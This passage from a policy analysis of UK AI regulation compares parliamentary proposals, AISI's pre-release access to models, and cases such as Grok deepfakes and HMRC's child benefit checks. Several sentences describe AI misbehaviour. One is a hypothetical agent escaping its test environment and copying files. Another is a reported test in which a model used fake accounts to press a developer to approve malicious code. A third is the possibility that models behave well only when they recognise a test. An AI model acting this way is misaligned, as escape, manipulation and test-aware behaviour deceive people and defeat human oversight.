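2. Public bodies have no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Companies' claims about safety do not need independent verification.
4. There are too few controls on how companies train and contain their models and use them internally before release.
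5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The state lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to hold someone liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The committee notes that Chinese companies increasingly release such models, and that the models are hard to control once released.

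Only the ninth gap directly covers the human rights committee's main complaint. Most of the others concern what happens inside an AI company, often before it has a product to sell. Suppose an AI agent being tested in a London laboratory escapes its test environment and copies files from another company's computers. If Parliament closed the gaps, the laboratory would have to report the escape, someone independent could check its account, and a public body could stop the laboratory from releasing the agent. Holmes's Authority could note a new risk to the economy but do little about it. The human rights committee's regulator might be able to act, depending on whether a brief escape counted as evading human control.

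The Business Committee does not think closing these gaps one by one would be enough. It suggests five approaches that could work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

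### A duty to prevent harm

The proposed duty to prevent harm sounds stricter than the human rights committee's due diligence duty, which a careful company could meet even if it missed a fault. Read literally, the proposed duty would put a developer in breach whenever its model did harm, however careful the developer had been. No developer of a general-purpose model could meet that standard, so Parliament would presumably impose a less strict duty.

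One possible model is the Bribery Act 2010. A company commits an offence under that Act if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI law on these lines would help with the problem of proof by making the developer show that it had tested its model properly and acted on the results.

The duty would fall on developers, whereas the human rights committee would put duties on everyone in the supply chain. In the recruitment example, the American company that trained the underlying model would clearly have the duty and the Leeds company might, but the retailer that rejected the applicant would not. Any remedy she had against the retailer would have to come from the committee's digital rights framework.

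### Who would stop a dangerous model

The Business Committee's summary says that a power to halt a model is missing but does not name the body that should have it. It says that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", whereas the human rights committee insists on independence.

Whether to accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for faster medical research is a political question, and voters can remove a minister who gets it wrong. But a minister who had promised growth from AI would be under great pressure not to stop a popular model the week before its launch. Parliament could split the decision by having ministers set the acceptable level of risk and a regulator judge whether a particular model exceeded it.

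The government may not be ready to choose. In October, a month before the Business Committee reported, Breese (2026) described it in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, the day Burnham called for international principles. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report. Both men list incident disclosure and independent checks, but a principle in an international compact would not by itself give anyone in Britain the power to stop a model.

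### Should AISI become a regulator?

At that meeting Burnham read from a letter he had just received from AISI, which warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. AISI can evidently get the prime minister's attention without regulatory powers. The Business Committee wants to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation that AISI relies on.

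Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, wants to make AISI permanent without turning it into a regulator. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in June that a future government could repurpose the institute or close it overnight. He had drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test advanced models before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. The bill did not come up in the ballot for private members' bills. Under his plan, AISI would advise on whether AI designed by other AI was safe to use or should be banned. Ministers could then act on the advice, if necessary using "Henry VIII powers", which let them change Acts of Parliament by regulation.

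AISI helps companies improve their models, which is one reason to separate testing from enforcement. Baroness Lloyd, the minister replying to the debate, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings. If AISI also had to decide whether those safeguards were good enough for release, it would be judging the results of its own advice.

Testers can have legal powers even if they are separate from the regulator, as they are in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can require people to hand over evidence after a crash. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and it does not punish airlines. The Civil Aviation Authority is the regulator. Parliament could likewise give AISI a legal right to examine models and let another body decide whether to stop one.

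The main objection to separating the regulator from AISI is that Britain has few people who can test the most advanced models, and the two organisations would compete for them. A regulator without its own testers would depend on AISI, and one that repeated AISI's tests could lose weeks while a dangerous model was in use. Separation still looks like the better design, provided the regulator must respond to AISI's warnings within a fixed time.

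### What other witnesses asked for

Michael Birtwistle's proposals on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute fall between the two plans. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK could learn from fields that use safety cases, in which an organisation must show that something is safe before using it. Regulators in these fields can also remove products from the market and punish people who break the rules. This approach is much tougher than Holmes's bill, and it is broader than the Business Committee's main concern, since a safety case could cover hospital software as well as a frontier model. Birtwistle also said that the bill Labour promised in 2024 would do too little about systems already in use, a criticism that would apply to any law covering only frontier models.

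Sarah Kiden was more concerned about skills, and told the same session that existing regulators would need retraining to deal with AI in their sectors. She also repeated another professor's remark that it is sometimes "good to be second". Kevin Fong was unsure what the UK could learn from other countries, so he wanted it to explore the subject carefully and urgently.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wrote *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* when ministers were still drafting a bill. In it, the institute sees many merits in leaving everyday uses of AI to sector regulators, though it says that many of them lack resources, powers and expertise. It suggests that frontier AI may need a more centralised approach.

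### The designs compared

| | Human rights committee's regulator | Holmes's AI Authority | Business Committee's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Breaches of human rights, from biased recruitment to AI that escapes control | AI risks across the economy, including discrimination and unauthorised use of creative work | Mainly frontier risks, such as cyber-attacks and loss of control, with a separate framework of digital rights |
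| Who is regulated | Everyone in the AI supply chain | Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI, and anyone who trains or supplies it | Mainly developers, plus criminal penalties for people who misuse models |
| Powers before release | Approval for high-risk systems and bans on some others | None to approve or block a system; it would receive records of training data | Access to models, evidence of safety, and controls on training and internal use |
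| Sanctions | Penalties and withdrawal from the market | Whatever offences and fines ministers create by regulation | Power to restrict or halt deployment; the summary gives no level of fines |
| Existing regulators | Probably continue, with the new body coordinating them | Keep their powers while the Authority aligns their work and looks for gaps | The government would have to explain how old and new laws fit together |
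| Role of AISI | The press notice objects to its lack of legal powers but proposes no remedy | None in the bill | Continues its testing and research, with stronger support |

### Could one body do all of this?

Much of Holmes's plan would fit easily into the human rights committee's regulator. A body that receives complaints about AI from every sector is well placed to see which sectors nobody supervises. But Holmes's Authority is also meant to judge the whole system, and the committee's regulator would be awkward in that role because it would have to assess its own performance too. Parliament could ask the National Audit Office or a parliamentary committee to judge the system instead.

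Holmes's Authority would also help companies get new products to market, and under clause 2 it would have to consider whether a restriction improves the UK's international competitiveness. Those are reasonable jobs for a coordinator, but if the Authority also had to approve high-risk products, a company that had spent a year developing one in the Authority's sandbox might expect a favourable decision.

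The frontier work would be much harder to add. Checking recruitment software takes statisticians and discrimination lawyers, while testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different specialists, whom AI companies can pay far more. The government may also want to keep some findings from frontier tests secret, but a rejected job applicant needs the regulator to publish its findings, or at least let her use them at a tribunal.

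The two kinds of work would also compete for the regulator's attention. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory, managers would understandably assign their best people to it, and the complaint about 1,000 job applications would wait. Something similar has already happened at AISI, which dropped bias from its agenda when ministers told it to concentrate on security. Work on everyday discrimination has also struggled to get funding. Holmes reports that the EHRC's budget has been frozen for more than a decade.

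Financial regulation went wrong in the opposite direction. The Financial Services Authority used to supervise both how banks treated their customers and whether they were likely to collapse. After the 2008 crisis, its chairman, Adair Turner, concluded that it had focused too much on the first task. Parliament later split the work between two regulators. An AI regulator that received thousands of complaints a month might make the same mistake and neglect the risk of a rare disaster that nobody had complained about.

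Separate budgets within one body would reduce this risk, but they would not settle who was in charge. The human rights committee's regulator must be independent of ministers if it is to investigate the DWP, whereas the Business Committee wants the government to decide which frontier risks are acceptable. A single Act could give ministers a say over one half of the regulator but not the other. Each half would then need its own rules and probably its own board, so Parliament might as well create two bodies.

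Two bodies would still have to share what they learned. If the American model in the recruitment example is a frontier model, a frontier regulator with access before release could test it for bias against women as well as for dangerous capabilities. If it tested only for dangerous capabilities, the Leeds company could unknowingly build on a biased model, and the body responsible for tackling discrimination would first hear of the bias from rejected applicants.

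## Whether anyone can stop a harmful system before release

On 4 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked three regulators whether any of them could approve or block a new AI product before its release. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC could not. William Malcolm of the ICO said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, "but we have no veto as such". Andrew Breeze of Ofcom did not answer directly. He had already said that Ofcom regulates particular uses of AI in the sectors Parliament has given it, and he later said that it has no powers at the stage where companies build the models.

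So none of the three could have kept the Leeds company's recruitment program off the market. But they can take some action before release, and one field already has something close to prior approval.

### What regulators can do in advance

An organisation must consult the ICO when its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. A vendor that has not noticed a bias in its program will therefore not consult the ICO about it. Once consulted, the ICO normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can warn that the plan is likely to break the law. It generally cannot order the organisation to stop until a breach has begun.

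A regulator can influence a system by raising concerns, even without the power to block its release. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. Meta went ahead that September after making it easier for people to object, and the ICO said it had not approved the plan. Malcolm told the committee that this kind of early work with developers is among the most effective things the ICO does. But the ICO was almost certain to hear about Meta's plan because Meta had told its users, whereas a small vendor can start selling a program without the ICO knowing it exists.

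Britain already requires checks on some medical AI before release. Software that diagnoses disease counts as a medical device, and manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk products need a certificate from an independent approved body before selling them. Stephenson called healthcare well regulated and contrasted it with social security. Britain has no equivalent requirement for software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claimants.

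### The minister's answer

Three weeks later Chakrabarti asked Kanishka Narayan which regulators could block an AI system that posed serious risks. Narayan did not name one. He pointed to the conditions for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act and said that an organisation should not go ahead without meeting them. Those conditions limit what organisations may do, and each organisation checks for itself whether it complies.

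Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that robust enforcement after release, combined with AISI's work with developers before it, felt like "an appropriate starting position". But the two mostly apply to different systems. AISI concentrates on very advanced models, so it would have no reason to look at the Leeds program before release. The ICO and the EHRC could investigate that program, but only once an employer was using it.

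The minister's combination is therefore strongest for frontier models. But even for those, it depends on AISI seeing a model in time, which did not happen in September 2026.

### AISI's access during 2026

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But a developer can refuse to share a model, or share it and then disagree with AISI's findings, and in either case can release it without breaking any general British law on AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

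In early September Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only Washington would now review the most advanced models.

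It emerged later that month that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official explained that the developers were "American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic announced that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so the British public was not immediately exposed to it.

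The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These were a bigger problem because, according to reports cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), AISI was not going to get access to the new models.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first report of the White House's request, but it lasted at least a month if counted from the news about Mythos 5.1.

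A day later Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). If these included the models launched in September, AISI was testing them 20 days after release. Such tests could still find faults for the companies to fix, but they could not serve as the check before release that Narayan had described to the committee in February.

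A legal right of access might not have solved this, since the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But refusing access would at least have broken British law, and Parliament could have barred developers from selling untested models in Britain. In October Narayan could only appeal to developers, telling them, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

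The government's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may go further, since Smith says it would let ministers require tests. But it would apply to developers as critical suppliers, and a developer does not supply an unreleased model to anyone. Ministers might be able to make an existing supplier test its next model before release, depending on the final wording and the regulations. MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)).

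Access to a model also does not guarantee reliable test results. In one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

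### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Enforcement after release, the other half of Narayan's answer, does not cover every AI chatbot. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if users cannot interact with each other through it and it does not search the live web. If two chatbots gave a teenager the same dangerous advice and only one had a search function, Ofcom could act only against the company behind that one.

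Parliament had eleven months to notice this gap between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the Online Safety Act becoming law. The gap then lasted at least 28 months, because in February 2026 ministers were still asking Parliament for the power to fill it, through the Crime and Policing Bill. The power was "permissive", which means that ministers could use it but did not have to. Passing the bill would not by itself bring any chatbot under Ofcom's supervision, because ministers would still have to make regulations.

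Narayan said the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots and called the remaining gap a "theoretical possibility". The government had also made content that encourages suicide or self-harm a priority under the Act, so services within its scope must look for it and remove it without waiting for a complaint. That duty does not protect people who use chatbots outside the Act. Lord Alton, who was chairing, reminded the minister that people had consulted AI about suicide and that one young person had then died.

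Even if every chatbot were in scope, Ofcom could not act on all harmful answers. Breeze explained that Parliament deliberately left out material that is legal but harmful to adults. For example, Ofcom could not intervene if a chatbot gave a 40-year-old wrong but lawful advice about her medicines.

Twenty-eight months is slow for a product that millions of people use, though action on other technologies has taken longer. Stephenson told the committee that police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. In both cases, companies or police forces could use the technology freely while ministers decided whether to change the law. Under prior approval, the developer would have to wait for approval before releasing the system.

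### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot built into X, Elon Musk's social media platform. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after reports that people were using Grok to make and share undressed pictures of real people and sexualised images of children (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on the user.

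Ofcom could investigate because X is a platform where users share content. If someone had made the same picture with a separate image generator and kept it on their own computer, the Act might not have applied. Breeze told the committee that image generators, like chatbots, do not fall squarely within Ofcom's remit.

The ICO can also examine the case under data protection law. A photograph of a real woman is personal data, so altering it can break that law even if nobody posts the result. Malcolm said in February that the ICO and Ofcom were working together on Grok, and Breeze said that Ofcom was examining whether X had properly considered people's privacy. Together, the two regulators could look at both the making and the spread of the pictures.

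The regulators have been much slower than the people making the pictures. In mid-October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it. It is unclear how far the ICO's side of the case has got. In September, Ofcom had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). Those measures are meant to stop the pictures from spreading on platforms, but they do not prevent anyone from making them.

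The Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to its service, and adding an image generator would probably count. But the platform doesn't have to wait for Ofcom to agree with the assessment. If X's assessment was poor, Ofcom could penalise the company later, but the pictures would already exist.

A check before release would probably have caught this fault. Within minutes, a tester could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting adult, asked Grok to undress her, and refused approval if it did. The Grok case is therefore strong evidence for the committee, but it supports a specific rule against releasing tools that make such pictures at least as well as it supports a general approval system.

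### Medicines and electricity

Chakrabarti argued for prior approval by comparing AI with medicines. She told the regulators that the drugs industry is a big business that employs many people and does enormous good, but can also do a lot of damage. She said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator, even though other bodies deal with privacy and human rights in healthcare.

Breeze replied that the choice of analogy was central to the question. He said AI might resemble pharmaceuticals and need specific regulation, or it might be a general-purpose technology like electricity, which governments tend to regulate through the sectors where its effects are greatest. He did not say which analogy was right, but he said that if a coordinating body were created, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.

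The comparison with medicines works well for AI that does one task. A drug company applies to sell a particular drug for a particular condition, and must show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Leeds company could make the same kind of application for its recruitment program.

It works less well for a general model, which has no equivalent of the medical condition named on a drug's label. Doctors can prescribe a drug for a use outside its licence, but they have medical training and are accountable for the decision. The manager who pasted 80 CVs into a writing assistant had no comparable training and did not know she was doing anything unusual.

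Electricity is a better comparison for general models, but it supports the government less than it might appear to. Nobody needs a licence for each new use of electricity, but a manufacturer must check that a kettle meets safety requirements before selling it, and must keep the evidence. Similarly, Parliament could leave most uses of a general model alone and still require safety checks on the products that companies build with it. The committee also wants duties before release, and these checks would not require a regulator to approve every product.

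Stephenson pointed out that AI "is not one thing", and gave live facial recognition and ChatGPT as examples from opposite ends of the range. This distinction seems the best answer to Chakrabarti. Facial recognition has a fixed purpose and could go through an approval process much like the one for medical devices, but ChatGPT could not, at least not as a whole.

### What an approval process needs

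A regulator deciding whether to approve a system has to know what the system is for. It also needs a test that resembles that use and a pass mark below which it refuses approval.

One of Stephenson's examples shows how this could work. HMRC, the tax authority, used travel data to try to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63% of the cases, the people had not permanently left. The data missed people who had come home across the Irish land border and others who had never taken their flight.

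If HMRC had needed approval first, it could have tested the method on 500 old cases, because the intended use was clear, and checked by hand where the people lived. With an error rate like the one Stephenson gave, about 315 of them would still have been in the country. Some people might accept an error rate of 5% and others only 1%, but no reasonable regulator would have accepted 63%.

Testing alone is not enough to stop a harmful system before release. Lefley described, for example, face-search software used by police, and Stephenson put its rate of false matches for black women at up to 9.9%. The software had a clearly defined use and the Home Office had test results, but the results came out only after police had started using it, and no law set a maximum error rate.

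General-purpose models lack most of what this process requires. They have no single use, and Breeze noted that even a companion chatbot and a therapy chatbot raise different issues. Testers can try thousands of requests and still miss the one that causes trouble. It is also not obvious what failure rate should be acceptable. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, and people have ten million such conversations a week, that happens 1,000 times a week. People might still be getting better advice than they would have found on a search engine.

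The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has not defined which risks are acceptable, so AISI also has no official standard for deciding whether a system passes.

A regulator could set a pass mark for a short list of specific dangers. It could test whether a model will produce sexual images of children without knowing every use of the model, and the pass mark would be easy to set because no such image is acceptable. Ministers have already accepted this reasoning, since they created a separate criminal liability for developers in that area. Tests of whether a model would help someone with biological weapons would be harder to design but would follow the same logic. A model that passed would be safe only in those respects, and the regulator would have to say so clearly, or companies would advertise the approval as a general guarantee of safety.

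The committee is right that regulators can seldom use their existing powers before a system does harm. Its remedy suits recruitment software, benefit checks and police cameras much better than general models. For general models, a few mandatory tests would be more realistic than full approval.

### Evidence that would settle it

The best evidence would come from reviewing past failures. Researchers could take 50 known cases of harmful AI in Britain and ask someone who doesn't know how they turned out to design the tests a regulator could reasonably have run at the time. The designer must not know the outcomes because almost any fault looks easy to find afterwards. The case for requiring approval before release would be very strong if the tests would have caught 40 of the 50, but if they would have caught only ten, the government would have good reason to spend its money on faster enforcement.

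A similar exercise should cover systems that did no harm. An approval process that caught every faulty recruitment program but rejected half the good ones would greatly disadvantage employers and applicants. Medical software offers some data, because manufacturers have for years had to get certificates. The records of refusals, delays and later recalls would show how often certification catches faults and how often it misses them.

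AISI could settle the narrower question about frontier models by publishing a log. For each major model on sale in Britain, it would list when AISI got access, when the model was released, how many serious problems AISI found and how many of them the developer fixed before release. AISI could keep the technical details secret. If the log showed that the September 2026 interruption was the only one and that developers nearly always fixed what AISI found, voluntary access would look much safer than it does now.

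The most useful figure on enforcement after release would be the time between the first credible report of a harm and the day the harm stopped. Ofcom and the ICO could publish this figure for Grok, along with an estimate of how many pictures people made in that time.

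## Whether one regulator would do better than many

If Parliament created powers to test and stop AI systems, it could give them to a new regulator or share them among existing ones. At least 13 regulators already have remits that touch AI, according to Computer Weekly. That is a problem only if having so many slows them down or leaves some harms that none of them covers. Regulators may also fail because they lack money or a clear legal standard to enforce, and a new body would not by itself fix either problem. The Joint Committee on Human Rights discusses fragmentation, resources and technical expertise separately in its report, so it evidently doesn't see fragmentation as the only problem.

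### The regulators' own case

The regulators who gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 wanted more funding first. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said the government should start by funding existing regulators properly, and funding them to work together. Extra staff could start on AI cases within months, using the regulators' existing powers.

The EHRC has the most to gain. Stephenson said its budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, the minimum it then needed to carry out its legal functions, and has stayed there since, apart from a small rise expected in 2026–27. She also said the budget had been cut by 35% over ten years, during which the EHRC took on more work, such as gender pay gap reporting. If she means a cut after inflation, restoring the budget's old value would cost about £9 million a year.

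When a member asked about bias in AI, Stephenson said that the EHRC could already examine the data behind a system that seemed to discriminate. Its difficulty was "less about powers" than about capacity. With more money, it would examine social security and criminal justice more closely, because she thinks regulation is weaker there. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the spending review, but she said that nobody had done so with the EHRC. Local Government Lawyer reported a similar earlier complaint from the EHRC, that ministers wanted it to apply the white paper's five principles but had given it no additional resources.

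Ofcom is much better equipped, with around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. William Malcolm of the ICO was also fairly content, saying that it had the powers it needed over personal data and that companies would have to pay for the technical audits it is gaining the power to order.

Computer Weekly reports that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator". In the transcript, however, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said how he would want such a body to delegate but did not ask for one. If it delegated, a complaint that a chatbot on a social media site was showing pornography to children would go straight to Ofcom. The central body would keep the cases that fell outside every existing regulator's remit, and would not need to recruit a second set of online safety experts.

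Regulators naturally defend their own budgets and remits, but the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, came to a similar view in 2020. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports the committee's conclusion that a new AI regulator would "inevitably overlap" with existing ones. The committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to be given a statutory basis, look for gaps in regulation and advise regulators. Ministers never gave the centre that statutory basis. Lord Holmes's AI Authority would do much the same job. Britain has not tried this cheaper remedy, though it has now been proposed twice.

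### A rich regulator can also be slow

Financial regulation is the best evidence that money alone is not enough. The Financial Conduct Authority raises more than £700 million a year from the firms it regulates, oversees a well-defined industry, and belongs to the DRCF. Yet in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the government were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance, according to Borden Ladner Gervais' *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a judgment by MPs rather than a measured failure, but a shortage of funds does not easily explain it.

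Ofcom's 60 specialists may also be too few. Breeze estimated that the Online Safety Act covers about 150,000 services, or 2,500 per specialist. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* mentions concerns about Ofcom's capacity and says any new AI regulator would also need substantial expertise and resources. If the government would not fund the 13 existing regulators, it might not fund a new one either.

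Breeze could not immediately think of anything the three regulators left uncovered, because the ICO and the EHRC have remits across the whole economy. But the EHRC may have legal power over a benefits program and have no one monitoring it. More money would help if the EHRC spent it on such monitoring, and a new regulator would help only if it had money too.

### HMRC's child benefit checks

Stephenson's example of weak regulation was HMRC's search for people who had moved abroad and kept claiming child benefit. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, describes the search in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) in enough detail to show which remedy would have helped.

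The Home Office compared airline records with HMRC's list of claimants and picked out people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the airline records could be wrong, because they show only who intended to travel. So in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that each person was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the others it was unsure about and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

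When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial tax check because it could not use experienced staff as planned and thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one. Some claimants received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, and families who had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin were among those who lost their payments.

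The 63% error rate that Stephenson gave also appears in The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC later said it had reinstated about 17,000 cases, or 71%, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The National Audit Office counted differently and found that 59% were either entitled to the money or dropped out after a tax check, and that HMRC confirmed 38% as ineligible.

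High error rates are not unusual in this work. Only about half of enquiries in HMRC's other child benefit checks find an ineligible claimant. A flag that is wrong half the time may be a good reason to question a claimant, but it is a poor reason to stop her payments before she can answer. In the pilot, HMRC suspended 3,656 people's payments before they could answer, and the pilot's 61% success rate implies that roughly 1,400 of them were entitled to the money.

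A review board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury considered the pilot and approved a wider rollout, so the scheme had already been through something like prior approval. But the board let HMRC keep suspending payments before asking questions, and did not require it to report later changes to the process. Even careful testing of the method on old cases would not have revealed that HMRC was going to drop its main safeguard.

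A single AI regulator probably would not have stopped this. Comparing two lists is ordinary data matching, which an AI Act with a narrow definition of AI would not cover. Even under a broad definition, the regulator's approval would have been one of several. HMRC's agreement with the Home Office for the pilot required a data protection assessment, compliance with a statutory code and a minister's approval. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* records that HMRC completed another assessment for the full scheme. A new regulator would have made a difference only if HMRC had needed its permission to change the process as well as to start it.

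SC Magazine UK reports that the ICO contacted HMRC after the suspensions had begun. More money might have let it look into the pilot sooner. But a bigger budget would not change a regulator's attitude, and the Open Rights Group, which discussed the pilot in evidence to MPs, argues that the ICO makes data protection law less effective.

Money would have done more good inside HMRC. The department expected to save £14 for every £1 it spent, so hiring enough experienced staff should have paid for itself. The National Audit Office also found that HMRC had put no single senior official in charge, and that staff made important decisions without enough scrutiny. Merging regulators would not have helped with this confusion over responsibility, because it was within one department.

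A specific rule on notice would have helped most. Since March 2026 HMRC has given people a month to prove their entitlement before it suspends payments. Before then, more than 8,000 genuine claimants had lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. If Parliament had required a month's notice from the beginning, most of them could have kept their money while they replied, whether the suspicion came from AI, an airline list or a neighbour.

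Under pressure from journalists and MPs, HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. A regulator would have struggled to complete an investigation in that time. It might have noticed the pattern a little earlier if claimants had complained to it, but they were already calling HMRC, which had handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme by February.

### Police facial recognition

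The committee has a better argument in policing, where forces have used live facial recognition since 2016 without a specific law governing it. The false match rate of up to 9.9% for black women comes from searches of stored photographs on the police national database, so it does not measure how accurate the live cameras are.

The ICO, the EHRC and police inspectors shared responsibility during those ten years. England and Wales also have a Biometrics Commissioner, but Parliament designed the commissioner's powers over biometric data for DNA and fingerprints, not faces. None of these bodies could set a maximum error rate for every force, which fits JUSTICE's finding that policing had plenty of oversight but still had gaps.

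One regulator with power to set that limit could have ended the uncertainty years ago, though it would not have to regulate all AI. Scotland passed an Act in 2020 to create a biometrics commissioner, and since 2022 a statutory code has covered the police's use of facial images there. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for facial recognition and on a new body to oversee police use of biometrics. A specialist body like this would cover fingerprints and faces together, which makes sense because the same police officers use both.

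More money for existing regulators would have achieved less than a clear standard. A better-funded EHRC could have investigated the database software sooner or supported a court case, but Parliament needed to set a standard, or tell somebody else to set one, before any regulator could enforce it. With a clear standard in force, even the existing regulators might have been enough.

Stephenson said that London's police had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Even perfectly accurate software would not change that, because police commanders decide where to put the cameras. A regulator that approved the software might find no fault, while the EHRC would recognise a possible case of discrimination. This is the strongest practical reason for leaving AI in each field to people who know that field.

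### Coordination among four, and among thirteen

The regulators' case depends on their ability to work together. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in July 2020 with three members, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined later. According to Breeze and Malcolm, the forum lets members share expertise, has run an advice service for companies with new products, and recently gathered industry's views on AI agents. It also worked with the Equality and Human Rights Commission on a single project about fairness.

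Most of this helps businesses comply with the law, but a benefit for someone with a complaint is harder to find. The forum has no legal powers and cannot order a member to take a case. IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector* reports that a Lords committee called the forum "a small step" when it was new, and worried that it had no robust way to resolve conflicts between regulators. Elizabeth Denham, who was about to leave her post as information commissioner, wanted legal gateways for sharing information so that large technology companies could not play one regulator off against another.

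Alex Sobel asked in February whether the forum had gaps in its membership. Breeze said the forum would add members if it spotted a gap, but that "four is about right", partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. The arithmetic supports him, since four regulators have six pairs that may need to talk to each other, and 13 have 78.

That answer also weakens the regulators' case. If the forum works because it is small, it cannot do the same for all 13 regulators, and the EHRC is among those outside it. A central coordinator would reduce the problem to 13 relationships, one with each regulator. It could also run a shared complaints line, so that someone like the Uber Eats courier would know where to complain. The coordinator could do both without taking over any regulator's enforcement powers.

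A single regulator would have an advantage where two laws make competing demands. Malcolm gave the example of data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs. He said using less data can sometimes make a system more biased. The Leeds company in the earlier example could not properly check its recruitment program for racial bias without knowing some applicants' ethnicity. The ICO would ask why it held such sensitive information, and the EHRC would ask why it had not tested for bias. The two regulators can write joint guidance, and the ICO already has guidance on bias, but if they disagreed about a particular product, the company would have nobody to settle the disagreement.

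### Five bodies became Ofcom

Parliament has solved a problem like this before by merging regulators. In December 2003 Ofcom took over from five bodies that dealt separately with commercial television, radio, broadcasting standards, telecoms and the radio spectrum. Companies had begun to sell television, telephone and internet services together, so one company could have to answer to several regulators about the same business.

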